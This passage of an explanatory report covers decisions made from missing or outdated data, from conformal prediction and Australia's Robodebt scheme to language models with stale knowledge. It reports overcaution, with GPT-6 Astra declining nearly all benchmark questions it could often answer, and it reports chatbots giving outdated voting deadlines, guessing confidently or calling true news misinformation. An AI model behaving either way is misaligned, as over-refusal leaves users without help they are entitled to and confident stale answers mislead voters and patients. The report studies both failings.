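where X₁ is the adjustment for fitness, X₂ is the adjustment for the blood test, and ε is noise that no input explains. Assume that all three are independent and follow the normal bell curve, each with an average of zero and a variance of 1.

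With a complete file, the only error in the prediction is ε, which has a standard deviation of 1 day, so an interval of 1.96 days either side covers 95% of stays. If the software replaces X₂ with its average of zero, the error becomes X₂ + ε. The variance doubles to 2, and the standard deviation rises to √2, or about 1.41 days. The same interval now extends only 1.39 standard deviations either side, so the chance that a stay falls outside it more than triples, from 5% to about 17%. The software still displays the patient's predicted stay of 9.0 to 13.0 days as a 95% interval.

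The honest interval is 1.96 × √2, or about 2.77 days either side, which gives her 8.2 to 13.8 days. Zaffran, Dieuleveut and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Missing Values*, derive the general rule for models of this kind. For a 95% interval it amounts to

margin = 1.96 × √(variance of the noise + variance due to the missing inputs)

where the second term counts only what the recorded inputs can't predict. If fitness and the blood test had a correlation of 0.6, for example, a good guess from the fitness score would leave 0.64 of the blood test's variance unexplained, and the honest margin would be about 2.51 days. This is why guessing from other fields can be better than using the average, though it doesn't justify the original 1.96.

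One important missing field can add more uncertainty than several minor ones, so the number of empty fields is a poor measure of how much uncertainty they add. If the blood test's effect on the stay were three times as large, the interval labelled 95% would cover only 46% of stays when the blood test field was empty.

### Intervals that widen with the gaps

A tool can show the effect of a gap by filling it several times with different plausible values. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* proposes this for patients in hospital with COVID-19. The software makes five random draws for each missing value, and the user sees the range of predicted risks as well as their average. A wide range means the missing value matters. But the method assumes that data are missing at random, and five draws give only a rough estimate of the spread. In the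 example of the hospital stay, the range would also leave out the noise, which is half the uncertainty.

Conformal prediction sets the margin from the tool's past errors instead. The developer holds back the records of some past patients, predicts their stays, and finds the margin that would have captured 95% of the actual stays, with a small correction for the size of the sample. The tool puts this margin around each new prediction. This works with any model and however the data are distributed, provided the new patients are like the held-back ones. After a change such as the opening of the follow-up clinic, the margin may therefore no longer capture 95% of stays.

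Zaffran and colleagues proved that the guarantee still holds after missing values are imputed, whatever the reason they are missing, but only on average over all patients. If a fifth of patients in the example lack the blood test, a margin of 2.16 days will cover 95% of stays overall, but 97% for patients with the test and only 87% for those without it. An auditor who checked only the overall figure would miss this difference.

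Calculating a separate margin for each combination of missing inputs would solve this in principle, but ten inputs have 1,024 combinations, and most hospitals would have few or no past patients for many of them. Zaffran and colleagues instead create the gaps artificially. When a patient arrives without a blood test, the software hides the held-back patients' blood tests too, fills them in as it would hers, and measures how far off the predictions are. In the example, those errors would have a standard deviation of about 1.41 days, so the margin would be about 2.77 days.

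Some held-back patients will be missing values that the new patient has. One version of the method discards these patients, which can leave few to work with. The other keeps them, but their extra missing values tend to make its intervals wider than necessary.

The researchers tried both on 28,855 severely injured patients, predicting each patient's level of platelets (which help blood to clot) on arrival at hospital. They aimed for 90% coverage. Standard conformal prediction met that target overall but fell short for patients with complete data, so patients with missing data aren't always the ones who get less reliable predictions. The new methods brought coverage closer to 90% for the different patterns of missing data and made the intervals shorter on average. The comparison left out patterns with 200 patients or fewer, which a hospital would have the least experience with.

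The original proof that coverage holds for each pattern of missing data requires data to be missing completely at random, an assumption that fails when doctors order tests because they are worried. Simulations in *Fair Conformal Prediction for Incomplete Covariate Data* (2025) suggested that similar methods keep their coverage under all three kinds of missingness, but the paper's proof needed the same assumption. *Mask-Conditional Conformal Prediction* (Fan, Park and colleagues, 2025) then introduced a method with a coverage guarantee for general causes of missingness and much narrower intervals than earlier methods of this type.

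*Beyond Imputation* (2026) warns that requiring exact coverage for every pattern of missing data can make intervals too wide to be informative. A ward manager can't plan beds around a predicted stay of between 2 and 20 days, though she does learn that she should get the blood test done. The 95% coverage guarantee also applies to patients with the same gaps as a group, not to a particular patient with particular values in her other fields.

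### Gaps that software cannot see

All these methods begin with software detecting an empty field, so they can't flag an unobserved factor, which has no field. Suppose that X₂ in the example is the effect of having nobody at home to help, rather than a blood test, and that the developers never included it. The model's past errors will already reflect the omission, so a margin based on them will be about 2.77 days, and 95% of stays will fall within it. The tool's margin is therefore more accurate when a factor was never included than when an input that is usually available happens to be missing.

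But the tool can't identify which patients the factor affects. For a patient whose situation at home will add two days, the same interval has only a 78% chance of being right, and nothing on the screen distinguishes her from anyone else. A nurse who has talked to her may know about her situation.

Sometimes a record has a place for a fact, but a blank there looks the same as a "no". *Development of risk prediction models to predict urine culture growth*, the plan for a study of emergency patients, explains that hospital records don't distinguish a diagnosis that was never made from one that was made but not recorded. If a patient had an earlier operation at another hospital, her file may not mention it. The researchers then have to assume it never happened, and the software treats her history as complete.

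### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when an organisation treats a filled-in value as a fact. From 2015 to 2019, the Department of Human Services used the scheme to find and recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. The law based a person's benefit on their earnings in each fortnight. The department had the fortnightly earnings that people had declared, but it checked them against tax office data, in which employers might report only a yearly total.

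The public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), described how the department filled in the missing information. A computer compared the two sources and, where they differed, the department told the person to explain the difference online. If she didn't reply, couldn't explain the difference, or only confirmed the employer's total, the system divided that total evenly over the fortnights in the period, which was often the whole year. Wherever the resulting figure was more than she could earn without losing benefit, the system calculated that she had been overpaid and raised a debt.

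For example, take a student who earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then stops work and claims a study payment for the second half. She correctly declares no earnings while on the payment. Averaging her A$26,000 over 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 a fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. If her payment fell by 50 cents for every dollar of earnings above A$400, the system would calculate an overpayment of A$300 a fortnight. She would get a demand for A$3,900 and owe nothing. (The sums are invented, but Deanna Amato, whose court case helped to end the scheme, had worked full time for six months and then claimed a study payment in just this way.)

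Such cases were normal. Peter Whiteford, who analysed benefit records for the Royal Commission, reported in an Austaxpolicy article that few recipients with earnings had a stable income over the year. The share ranged from under 3% of those on youth payments to between 5% and 10% of those on parenting payments. Among people whose income varied, more than 90% had periods in which it differed from their average by over A$100 a fortnight. These errors were unlikely to cancel out, because people tend to claim benefits when they are earning little, so the annual average will often overstate their pay in the fortnights when they claim.

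The department could have obtained the missing data. Before Robodebt, its officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious cases a year, and when a recipient couldn't explain a discrepancy, they required the employer to provide more detailed pay records. Under Robodebt, the department instead treated a discrepancy as grounds for a debt unless the recipient could disprove it, and it planned to do this for 866,857 possible overpayments from the first three financial years alone.

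Disproving a debt was hard because the reviews went back as far as five years, while the department's own website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had also closed. Many former recipients never saw the letters, which the department sent to old addresses or to online accounts that people no longer checked. Out-of-date contact details therefore led to missing pay data. In trials in 2015, only about 40% of people made contact. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* reproduces the Commission's calculation that, at full scale, 60% of the planned reviews would therefore lead to debts that were probably inaccurate. By 27 January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system.

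Few people outside the department could see that the figures were estimates. The debt notices didn't explain the calculation, and people who confirmed their annual total weren't warned that the system would average it over the year. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) reports that the 2015 Cabinet proposal didn't mention averaging either. It found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading colleagues preparing the proposal and the other by misleading the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the system raised accurate debts based on the available information. But that information also showed that nobody had checked what most of these people earned in each fortnight.

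In September 2019 the government's chief legal adviser, the Solicitor-General, concluded that averaged income could not establish a debt without evidence that the person's pay had been steady. The government later repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts of A$1.751 billion. The Royal Commission knew of people who had died by suicide after the department pursued them for alleged debts. It recommended that agencies that automate decisions explain the process in plain language and open their rules to independent experts.

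In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in compensation, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The government had expected the budget package containing Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years. The scheme has instead cost it more than A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026).

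## How language models come to advise from old or partial information

Unlike Robodebt's computer, a language-model assistant has no fixed list of inputs. It draws on what it learned from text during training, the user's message, any web pages it finds, and perhaps notes saved from earlier conversations. Any of this can be old or incomplete, often with no outward sign.

In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) give an example from their tests of Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released in 2024. They asked it indirectly whether factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood needed any intervention. It answered from outdated US workplace standards, which tolerate higher levels, and didn't mention that EU rules from February 2024 had set a limit of 15. Nothing in the reply suggested that its information might be old.

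### Knowledge that stops at the cutoff

Developers train a language model on a huge body of text and usually release it some months after they stop collecting that text. What the model learned in training stays fixed until the next version. Its knowledge cutoff is the date after which the training data includes little or no text.

In 2023, Vu and colleagues published FreshQA, an early test of how outdated information affects language models' answers. Some of its 600 questions are about facts that never change, and others are about facts that change every few years or every few weeks. The models of the time did poorly on the fast-changing facts, and adding search results to the question greatly improved their answers.

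Models released in 2026 know much more than earlier ones, but they still lack recent information. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) gave models only a company's name and a quarter and asked for its earnings per share, with no access to the web. It accepted any figure within 10% or five cents of the true one, whichever was more generous. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, was right about 87% of the results that companies published between May and October 2025, but only 31% of those published between July and October 2026. Many of even these later correct answers were probably extrapolated, since the test required an answer and a company's earnings often resemble last year's. A user would have seen a precise figure in dollars and cents whether the model had recalled the result or guessed it.

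### Why a single cutoff date misleads

A model's knowledge thins out gradually, as it did for medical guidelines, and at different times for different subjects. A stated cutoff of June 2026 is therefore only a rough guide to which events the model knows about.

*Dated Data* (2024), by Cheng and colleagues, introduced the idea of an effective cutoff, the date at which a model's knowledge of a particular source actually ends. It compared how well models predicted versions of the same documents from different dates. The best match was often much older than the newest training data. Web crawls contain many old copies of pages, and the tools that developers use to remove duplicates had missed many of them. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026), by van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, repeated the method on Llama 3.1 8B and estimated an effective cutoff of May 2019,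 although the model's training data ran to December 2023.

A model can miss a change that happened years before its training cutoff. Nevada has let people register to vote on election day since 2019, yet PBS reported in 2024 that four of five chatbots in a test wrongly said Nevadans couldn't register in the last weeks before an election. The training data probably contained many pages describing the earlier rule, which may be why the chatbots got it wrong.

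Pęzik and colleagues looked for such gaps with 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025. They scored each answer from 0 to 2, put the scores in date order, and used an algorithm to find sudden drops. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, had a stated cutoff of January 2025. Its average score fell from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and then to 0.05 in December 2024. The earlier drop suggests that its information about the news became patchy almost two years before the stated date. But it declined to answer nearly half of the questions from the period between the two drops, so its scores may understate how much information it had.

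*FinCutBench* provides the most recent comparison of stated and measured cutoffs. It has 200 questions for each month from January 2023 to September 2026, covering Chinese and US economic policy, industries, markets and individual investments. Each question has four answer options, so blind guessing would score 25%. Li and colleagues fitted each model's monthly scores with a line that starts level, slopes down, and then levels off. The measured cutoff in this table is the month in which the line reaches the lower level.

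| Model | Stated cutoff | Measured cutoff | Range across subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | June 2026 | May (markets) to July (economy and policy) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 February 2026 | June 2026 | March (industries) to June (economy and policy, investments) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | June 2026 | March (markets) to August (economy and policy) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026, but January 2025 for some fields | March 2026 | March (economy and policy only) |

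(The latest dates for the first three models fall at the edge of the test period, so they are less certain.)

The measured cutoff marks the end of the decline in a model's scores, so a stated date that looks accurate or even cautious can still fall months after the decline began. Haiku 5.5's scores began to fall in October 2025. On the fitted line, it had lost half of its advantage on older questions by February 2026, four months before its stated cutoff. Sol's scores began to fall in November 2025, three months before its stated cutoff. People write about events for years after they happen, so the last months before a cutoff are probably always thinly covered. Anyone asking about those months should therefore be more cautious than the stated date suggests.

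Asking a model for its cutoff date doesn't help much. Pęzik and colleagues found that xAI's Grok-4 gave November 2023, although its knowledge ran to late 2024. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021, while OpenAI's stated date was July 2024 and the measured drop in the model's knowledge came in September 2023. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's knowledge may extend a few months past the official date, even if the model behaves as though it doesn't. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) found that models' claims about what they know were especially unreliable for precise numbers, even when the models could pick out the correct value.

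### Not knowing today's date

A language model has no clock, so unless the software around it supplies the date, it has to infer the date from its training. Suppose a traveller asks in December 2026 whether she can use her passport, which expires in March 2027, for a trip next week. Many countries require six months' validity. A model that assumes it is 2024 will calculate that she has more than 24 months left instead of about three.

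Van Adrichem and colleagues used two methods to measure which year language models treat as the current one. They asked the models directly, and they checked which verb tense the models used to continue phrases such as "In 1960 there". A model that continues with "was" treats 1960 as past, so the year at which it switches to "is" or "will" roughly indicates the year it treats as current. Both methods gave a year close to the end of the model's training data. For example, two versions of OLMo2, a small open model, both answered 2023 when asked what year it was. 2023 was the most common year in the examples used to teach them to follow instructions.

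Developers usually try to fix this by putting today's date in the system prompt, the standing instructions they give the model. In the study, adding various years to the prompt changed the year that models stated in 94.6% of cases, but changed the year implied by their verb tenses in only 1.7%. A model can therefore state the correct date and still write about last year as if it were in the future. Verb tense is very different from passport advice, so it remains unclear how often this leads to bad recommendations.

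Supplying a date can also backfire. Llama's standard template prints a knowledge cutoff of December 2023 just above today's date. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) found that changing today's date made some Llama models refuse ordinary test questions, which lowered their scores. Four other model families with similar templates didn't have this problem. The test included absurd dates such as the year 3846, so its results are weak evidence of how often Llama models refuse in normal use.

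### Treating real events as false

When a user mentions an event after a model's training cutoff, the model can judge it only by how well it fits what came before. In *When AI Gets It Wrong*, Taylor (2025) reports that Claude flagged news of the US bombing of Iranian nuclear facilities as misinformation. Taylor suggests that such an attack looked unlikely as of the model's January 2025 cutoff. An exporter who asked how the strikes would affect a shipment might then have received advice that assumed they hadn't happened.

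Some scepticism is useful, because people paste hoaxes into chatbots. A model with only old information can't tell a hoax from a surprising but true report. It needs fresh evidence, which the user can paste in or the model can search for.

### When searching brings back old or wrong pages

Most popular assistants can now search the web, but this can make up for old knowledge only if the model detects that it needs to search. The question about lead in the blood contained no word such as "latest" or "current", and Pęzik and colleagues warn that models with search tools may fail to detect when a question depends on the date.

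A web search may return a page that is out of date or that contradicts what the model learned. Suppose a model learned that voters must register 30 days before an election, and it finds a page that says 15. The model should normally use the page's figure if the page is newer than its own knowledge, but keep the figure it learned if the page is an old leaflet from 2018. To choose well, it needs the date of each piece of information, and many web pages show no date or show the date of a redesign.

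Voting rules are a demanding test of this because they vary between and within the 50 states and change from one election to the next, as States United's *AI and Elections* explains. McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), for the US broadcaster NPR, reports on a study of seven chatbots before the November 2026 midterm elections, which the consultancy Dewey Square Group ran for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate. The errors in 5.9% of answers could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline or turning up on the wrong day. On voting questions, Claude was wrong or out of date one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one time in four, and ChatGPT one time in ten. For one Michigan district, Claude gave registration deadlines later than the real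 ones.

Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers ran part of the study through its developer interface. The nonprofit said it had compared the developer and web versions and found similar results. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers. OpenAI said that an experiment designed to elicit a particular response did not represent normal use, apparently referring to a separate NPR test of whether chatbots would recommend candidates. None of the three companies gave a different error rate. The 13.9% figure includes mistakes other than outdated information, so it is an upper limit on how often answers were out of date.

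*Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reports an earlier study in which nearly a third of chatbots' answers about voting were incomplete or outdated. That share includes answers that were correct but incomplete, so the lower figure in October doesn't show that chatbots had improved.

*We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) describes a *Washington Post* test in which six chatbots produced more than 3,000 guides for addresses in every US county. The chatbots often gave wrong information because they cited inaccurate websites, many of which also appeared to have used AI. Two of the companies had agreements with suppliers of trusted election information, but these didn't prevent significant errors. A link may show voters where the information came from, but they still have to check whether the source is reliable.

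### Saved notes that no longer hold

Some assistants save notes from one conversation for use in later ones, so users may not have to supply the same information every time. If the man with the sore back mentions his blood thinner once, such an assistant can take it into account whenever he asks about painkillers.

A note that an assistant saves about a user's medicines can go out of date at any time. If his doctor takes him off a drug in May and he never mentions it, the assistant may still be steering him away from certain painkillers in December. He might not find out why, because the note affects the reply without appearing in it. An outdated note saying that he takes no other medicines is more dangerous, because it could lead the assistant to skip a question it would have asked a user it had no notes on.

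Software agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, write many of their own notes, and these can also mislead them. Suppose an agent that manages a company's travel finds a hotel's booking page broken and saves the note "hotel doesn't take online bookings". Later sessions may treat this guess as a fact and keep telephoning the hotel for months after the page is working again. The note should have recorded what the agent saw and when, so that a later session could try the page again.

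### What users leave out

The best evidence on how omissions like the blood thinner affect advice comes from a randomised Oxford study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026).

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common medical problems and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that someone should consider. The researchers then recruited 1,298 people in the UK and gave each up to two scenarios to handle as if they were at home. Some had to consult one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group could use whatever they normally would, and most used a search engine or a trusted health website. Each of the four groups produced 600 responses.

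When given the scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time. They were no better than the control group at choosing what to do and worse at naming conditions.

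Missing facts explain part of the 60-point gap. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in an average of about 69% of the conversations, down from 95% when they had the full scenario. That drop accounts for roughly 26 points. The other 34 or so arose when a chatbot mentioned a relevant condition but the person didn't put it in the final answer. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only a third were correct, so people had to pick out the good suggestions, which they did badly.

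Omitted facts explain at most those 26 points, and probably fewer. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in seven of those the user added more symptoms later. But the models also misinterpreted what people told them. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, and one was correctly told to seek emergency care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

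Command R+ searched the internet before replying, yet its users did no better than the control group. Current web pages can't make up for a symptom the patient hasn't mentioned. A doctor would ask about it, because patients often don't know which symptoms matter.

The researchers collected their data in 2024, and all three models are now old. Newer ones would very likely score higher on the scenarios alone. It is harder to predict whether members of the public would get more out of them, since the biggest losses came from the conversation. When the researchers had another language model play the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, much more often than the real people did. Tests with simulated users can therefore make an assistant look more helpful than it is.

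### Do models ask for what they need, or decline?

A model that lacks an important fact can ask for it. *QuestBench*, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2025, tested whether models can tell which fact to ask for. Each problem lacked one piece of information, and the model had to choose the question that would supply it. For example, if a problem asks for the cost of six apples but omits the price of an apple, the model should ask for that price. The leading models did well on school mathematics like this, but chose the right question only 40–50% of the time on logic and planning problems. They often chose the wrong question even for problems they could solve when given all the facts.

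When nobody can supply the missing fact, the model should abstain, or decline to answer. *AbstentionBench*, a 2025 study by researchers at Meta, tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions that included unknowable facts, false assumptions, missing context and outdated information. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones, and extra training in step-by-step reasoning made models 24% worse at it on average.

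Both studies used models that developers have since replaced, but current models still vary widely in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures this with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience, which lets a model decline. The firm's "hallucination rate" is

wrong answers ÷ all questions that the model did not answer correctly

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis reported rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. In November it reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. (The Opus and Astra figures are for the models' maximum effort setting.)

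Astra's 59% rate covers only the questions it didn't answer correctly, so it doesn't mean that Astra gets most questions wrong. A model that answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly and has a rate of 59% will get 236 wrong and decline 164. A model that answers only 300 correctly and has a rate of 11% will get 77 wrong and decline 623. The first model answers twice as many questions correctly, but when it lacks the answer, it is more likely to guess than to decline, and the user can't tell which of its answers are guesses.

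Models can also make the opposite mistake and decline to answer questions they could get right. Li and colleagues repeated their questions for January to September 2026 with an extra option, "I don't know". GPT-6 Astra, an earlier version of OpenAI's model, chose it 96.4% of the time. When it did pick an answer, it was right 98.4% of the time. When it had to answer every question, it got 53.8% right. Assuming it either had the answer or guessed at random among the four options, it had the answer to about 38% of the questions, over ten times the 3.6% it answered when it could decline. The wording of the instructions may partly explain this. Models were told to decline only when "the available information" was insufficient, and Astra may have interpreted that as the information in the question.

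### What the developers ask for, and the cost of too much caution

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents on how their models should behave. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says the model should be calibrated and open about its confidence, and should share relevant information without being asked. It also treats needless caveats and refusals as failures, because they deprive people of help.

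OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values. The foundation is faithfulness to what people intend, and honesty and transparency together form another of the five. The company dropped much of its detailed style guidance, reasoning that more capable models need judgment in cases the instructions don't cover. A 2025 version was more specific about uncertainty. It ranked responses from best to worst as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. By that ranking, a caveat makes an answer slightly better if it is wrong but slightly worse if it is right, so a model shouldn't add one to everything.

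How cautious a model should be depends on how much harm a mistake would do. In 1,000 of the *FinCutBench* questions, GPT-6 Astra would get about 538 right and 462 wrong if it had to answer them all. With the option to decline, it would get 35 right and about one wrong. Answering everything adds 503 right answers and 461 wrong ones, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does less than about 1.1 times as much harm as a right answer does good. That might be true for a pub quiz, but it is certainly false for drug doses. Real users also don't supply four options, so forced answers would be less accurate than in the test.

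An assistant can also ask too many questions. If it asks the man with the sore back about his age, weight, allergies, job, sleep and every medicine he takes, he might give up and take whatever is in the cupboard. A better assistant would ask only about the few facts that could make a painkiller dangerous for him, such as his other medicines. It should also give the date of its information when asked about a voting deadline, but it doesn't need to when asked how to boil an egg. If every reply carries the same warning, people can't use it to tell which replies need checking.

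### Two replies to one question

Suppose a factory worker writes that her blood test showed 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre and asks whether she needs to do anything. An assistant that relied on the same old standards as Llama 3.1 might reply:

> No, that is well below the level at which your employer would have to take you off the job. You can carry on as normal and wait for your next routine test.

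An assistant with exactly the same knowledge could instead reply:

> You may be able to keep working at that level. The workplace limits I know about would allow it, but my information is from before October 2023 and I haven't checked for newer rules. Some countries may have lowered their limits since. Which country do you work in, and are you pregnant or planning to be? Either answer could change my advice. Your workplace doctor or safety regulator can tell you the current limit.

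The longer reply gives her the same information, but also tells her how old it is and that it may not apply to her. If she says she works in Belgium, the assistant can search for the European limit. The assistant asks about pregnancy because lead can harm an unborn child at levels that workplace rules may allow for other adults. It doesn't ask about her age or job title, which would matter less.

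The cutoff date in the second reply has to be right, and a model may not be able to supply it. GPT-OSS-120B would have given a date two years before its knowledge dropped off. The developer would do better to measure the model's cutoff for the relevant subject and put it in the system prompt, along with today's date.

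## When to follow, qualify, check or override: the reasoning

What to do with old information depends on how much harm a mistake would do, as well as on the information's age. If the factory worker learns that her assistant's limits date from 2023, she still has to decide whether to carry on as normal or call the safety regulator. The city's register of vacant buildings is a simple enough case to work through in full.

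### How the stakes set an expiry date

Suppose a fire crew reaches a burning building that the register lists as vacant, and the city's tool advises the crew not to search it. Searching takes time and endangers firefighters, so it counts as a loss of 1. Leaving someone inside counts as a loss of 50. These numbers are invented, and only their ratio matters. Assume a search always finds and saves anyone who is there.

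If p is the chance that someone is inside, not searching costs 50p on average. That is more than the cost of searching when p is above 1/50, or 2%. In general, the crew should search when

chance that someone is inside > cost of searching ÷ cost of missing someone

An entry made today has a 1% chance of being wrong, so the crew should follow the advice. But people move into 3% of vacant buildings each year. By the decay formula given earlier, the chance that someone is inside passes 2% after about four months, and from then on the crew should override the advice and search.

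How long the entry stays reliable therefore depends on the stakes as well as on how fast buildings fill up. If missing someone counted as a loss of only 10, the threshold would be 10% and the entry would stay reliable for about three years. A firm that delivers leaflets might lose only twice as much by missing an occupant as by wasting a leaflet, and it could rely on the same entry for about 22 years. If missing someone counted as a loss of more than 100, the threshold would be under 1%, and even an entry made this morning would not be reliable enough.

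At a cost of 50, the crew would leave people inside 10 of every 1,000 buildings with brand-new entries. A fire service that finds this unacceptable, as most would, should use a higher cost.

### What a check is worth

Now suppose the crew can find out for certain whether anyone is inside, perhaps with a thermal camera, at a cost of 0.2. The crew then searches only if someone is there, so checking first costs 0.2 + p on average. The table compares the three options.

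| Age of entry | Chance that someone is inside | Cost of not searching | Cost of searching | Cost of checking first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made today | 1% | 0.50 | 1 | 0.21 |
| 4 months | 2% | 1.00 | 1 | 0.22 |
| 3 years | 10% | 4.8 | 1 | 0.30 |
| 10 years | 27% | 13.5 | 1 | 0.47 |

Checking has the lowest expected loss in every row, even for an entry made today. Its advantage is largest when the entry is four months old, where the other two options have equal expected losses. With these losses, checking is worthwhile whenever the chance that someone is inside is between about 0.4% and 80%.

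Real checks can be wrong, and a check is worth making only if some result would change the decision. Suppose the camera misses one occupant in ten but never gives a false alarm. With an entry made today, a clear reading lowers the chance that someone is inside from 1% to 0.1%, and the crew can leave. With a ten-year-old entry, a clear reading lowers it from 27% to 3.6%, which is still above the 2% threshold for searching. The crew should then search whatever the camera shows, so it can skip the check and save the 0.2.

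The source of the check also has to be more up to date than the record. If the crew phones a landlord who last visited in the spring, it only replaces an old entry with a slightly newer one, and the same calculation applies to the landlord's answer.

When the crew can't check the advice in time, they can still qualify it by acting on part of it. Suppose a quick look around the ground floor adds 0.3 to the expected loss and finds 80% of occupants. Missing the other 20% adds 10p, where p is the chance that someone is inside, so the expected loss is 0.3 + 10p. For an entry made today that is 0.40, less than for either not searching or searching fully. The quick look remains the best of the three until p reaches 7%, about two years after the inspection. After that the crew should search the whole building.

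### A light in the window

The crew may also know something that the register doesn't. Suppose firefighters see a light in an upstairs window, and such lights are ten times as common in buildings with someone inside as in empty ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, works with odds:

new odds = old odds × how many times likelier the clue is if someone is inside

Even if the entry is brand new, the crew should override the advice and search. The odds that someone is inside are 1 to 99 before the crew considers the light, which raises them to 10 to 99, a chance of about 9%.

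A weaker clue might not be enough. Suppose a firefighter thinks the building looks lived in, and firefighters get that impression from 60% of occupied buildings and 40% of empty ones. The impression is 1.5 times as likely if someone is inside, so it raises the chance that someone is there from 1% to 1.5%, still below the threshold for searching. But if the entry is three months old, the same impression raises the chance from 1.8% to 2.6%, and the crew should search. As the entry ages, it takes less evidence to justify overriding the advice.

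Leaving a building unsearched requires much stronger evidence when its entry is old. Suppose boarded-up windows are five times as common on empty buildings as on occupied ones. Seeing them would lower the chance that a building with a ten-year-old entry is occupied from 27% to about 7%, which is still too high to skip the search. To bring the chance below 2%, the clue would have to be about 18 times as common on empty buildings.

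### Meehl's broken leg

Psychologists have long asked how often people have information good enough to justify overriding a formula. In 1954 Paul Meehl, an American psychologist, published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared experts' predictions about people with those of simple formulas. The formulas usually did at least as well. Meehl also described a case in which anyone should overrule a formula. As Grove and Meehl retold it in 1996, a sociologist's formula gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday. It would be absurd to stick to that estimate after learning that the professor broke his leg a few days ago and is in a hip cast.

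Broken legs are rare, so the formula's designers left them out. But there are many kinds of rare fact, and together they could affect a sizable share of cases. An expert who noticed them could in principle do better than any formula.

In most studies comparing experts with formulas, the experts did not do better. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) summarises two reviews of this research. The first, from 2000, covered 136 comparisons. Formulas were clearly better in 46% of them, experts were clearly better in fewer than 6%, and the rest were close. In the second, from 2006, formulas did better in 52% of 48 comparisons and experts in 10%.

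Recht argues that this result is true almost by definition. Suppose 90 of 100 past patients with identical files recovered. If the future resembles the past, predicting recovery for every such patient will be right about 90% of the time. A doctor who has only the file can't tell which patients are the exceptions, so each time she predicts that one won't recover, she lowers her expected accuracy. She can do better only if she knows something that isn't in the file.

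In *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Dawes, Faust and Meehl gave the best-known reply to the broken-leg argument. They wrote that experts who are free to overrule a formula find too many exceptions, and that more of their corrections are wrong than right.

Grove and Meehl showed that this follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose an expert and a formula each make 1,000 yes-or-no predictions and disagree on 100. They score the same on the other 900, so the 100 disagreements decide which does better. The expert finishes 20 ahead if she is right on 60 of them and 20 behind if she is right on 40. Studies find that experts usually do no better than formulas, so experts can't usually be right in more than half of their disagreements with them. Grove and Meehl say people overlook this because they remember the mistakes they caught and forget the ones they introduced.

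The same paper points out a gap in the argument. Many disagreements don't involve special facts, and the expert may just weigh the ordinary facts badly or inconsistently. Suppose that of the 100 disagreements, 20 involve a real broken leg and the expert is right on 16 of those, while the other 80 come from inconsistent weighing and she is right on only 30. She is right on 46 in all, so her overrides look harmful. But if a manager banned only the broken-leg overrides, only 34 of the 100 decisions would be right. The manager should ban the other 80 instead. Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had separated the two kinds, but later research on overrides at work has begun to do so.

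### When an override should beat the model

Grove and Meehl explain that the broken leg example is convincing because both the injury and its effect are almost certain. Anyone can see the cast, and everyone knows it will keep the professor at home. A parole board that overrides a formula because a prisoner seems to have changed can't be sure of either the change or its effect on his behavior. Grove and Meehl therefore advise experts to override a formula only occasionally, when the facts are clear-cut.

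Together, this advice and the threshold rule suggest that an override should improve on the model when four conditions hold: the person is sure of a fact, the fact has a strong and well-understood link to the outcome, the model hasn't already used it, and it is enough to move the probability across the threshold. The light in the window meets all four, unless the owner has put it on a timer to deter burglars, which would weaken the link. The third condition is easy to overlook. If the hospital model's inputs already include heart failure, a nurse who raises a patient's estimated risk because of heart failure counts it twice.
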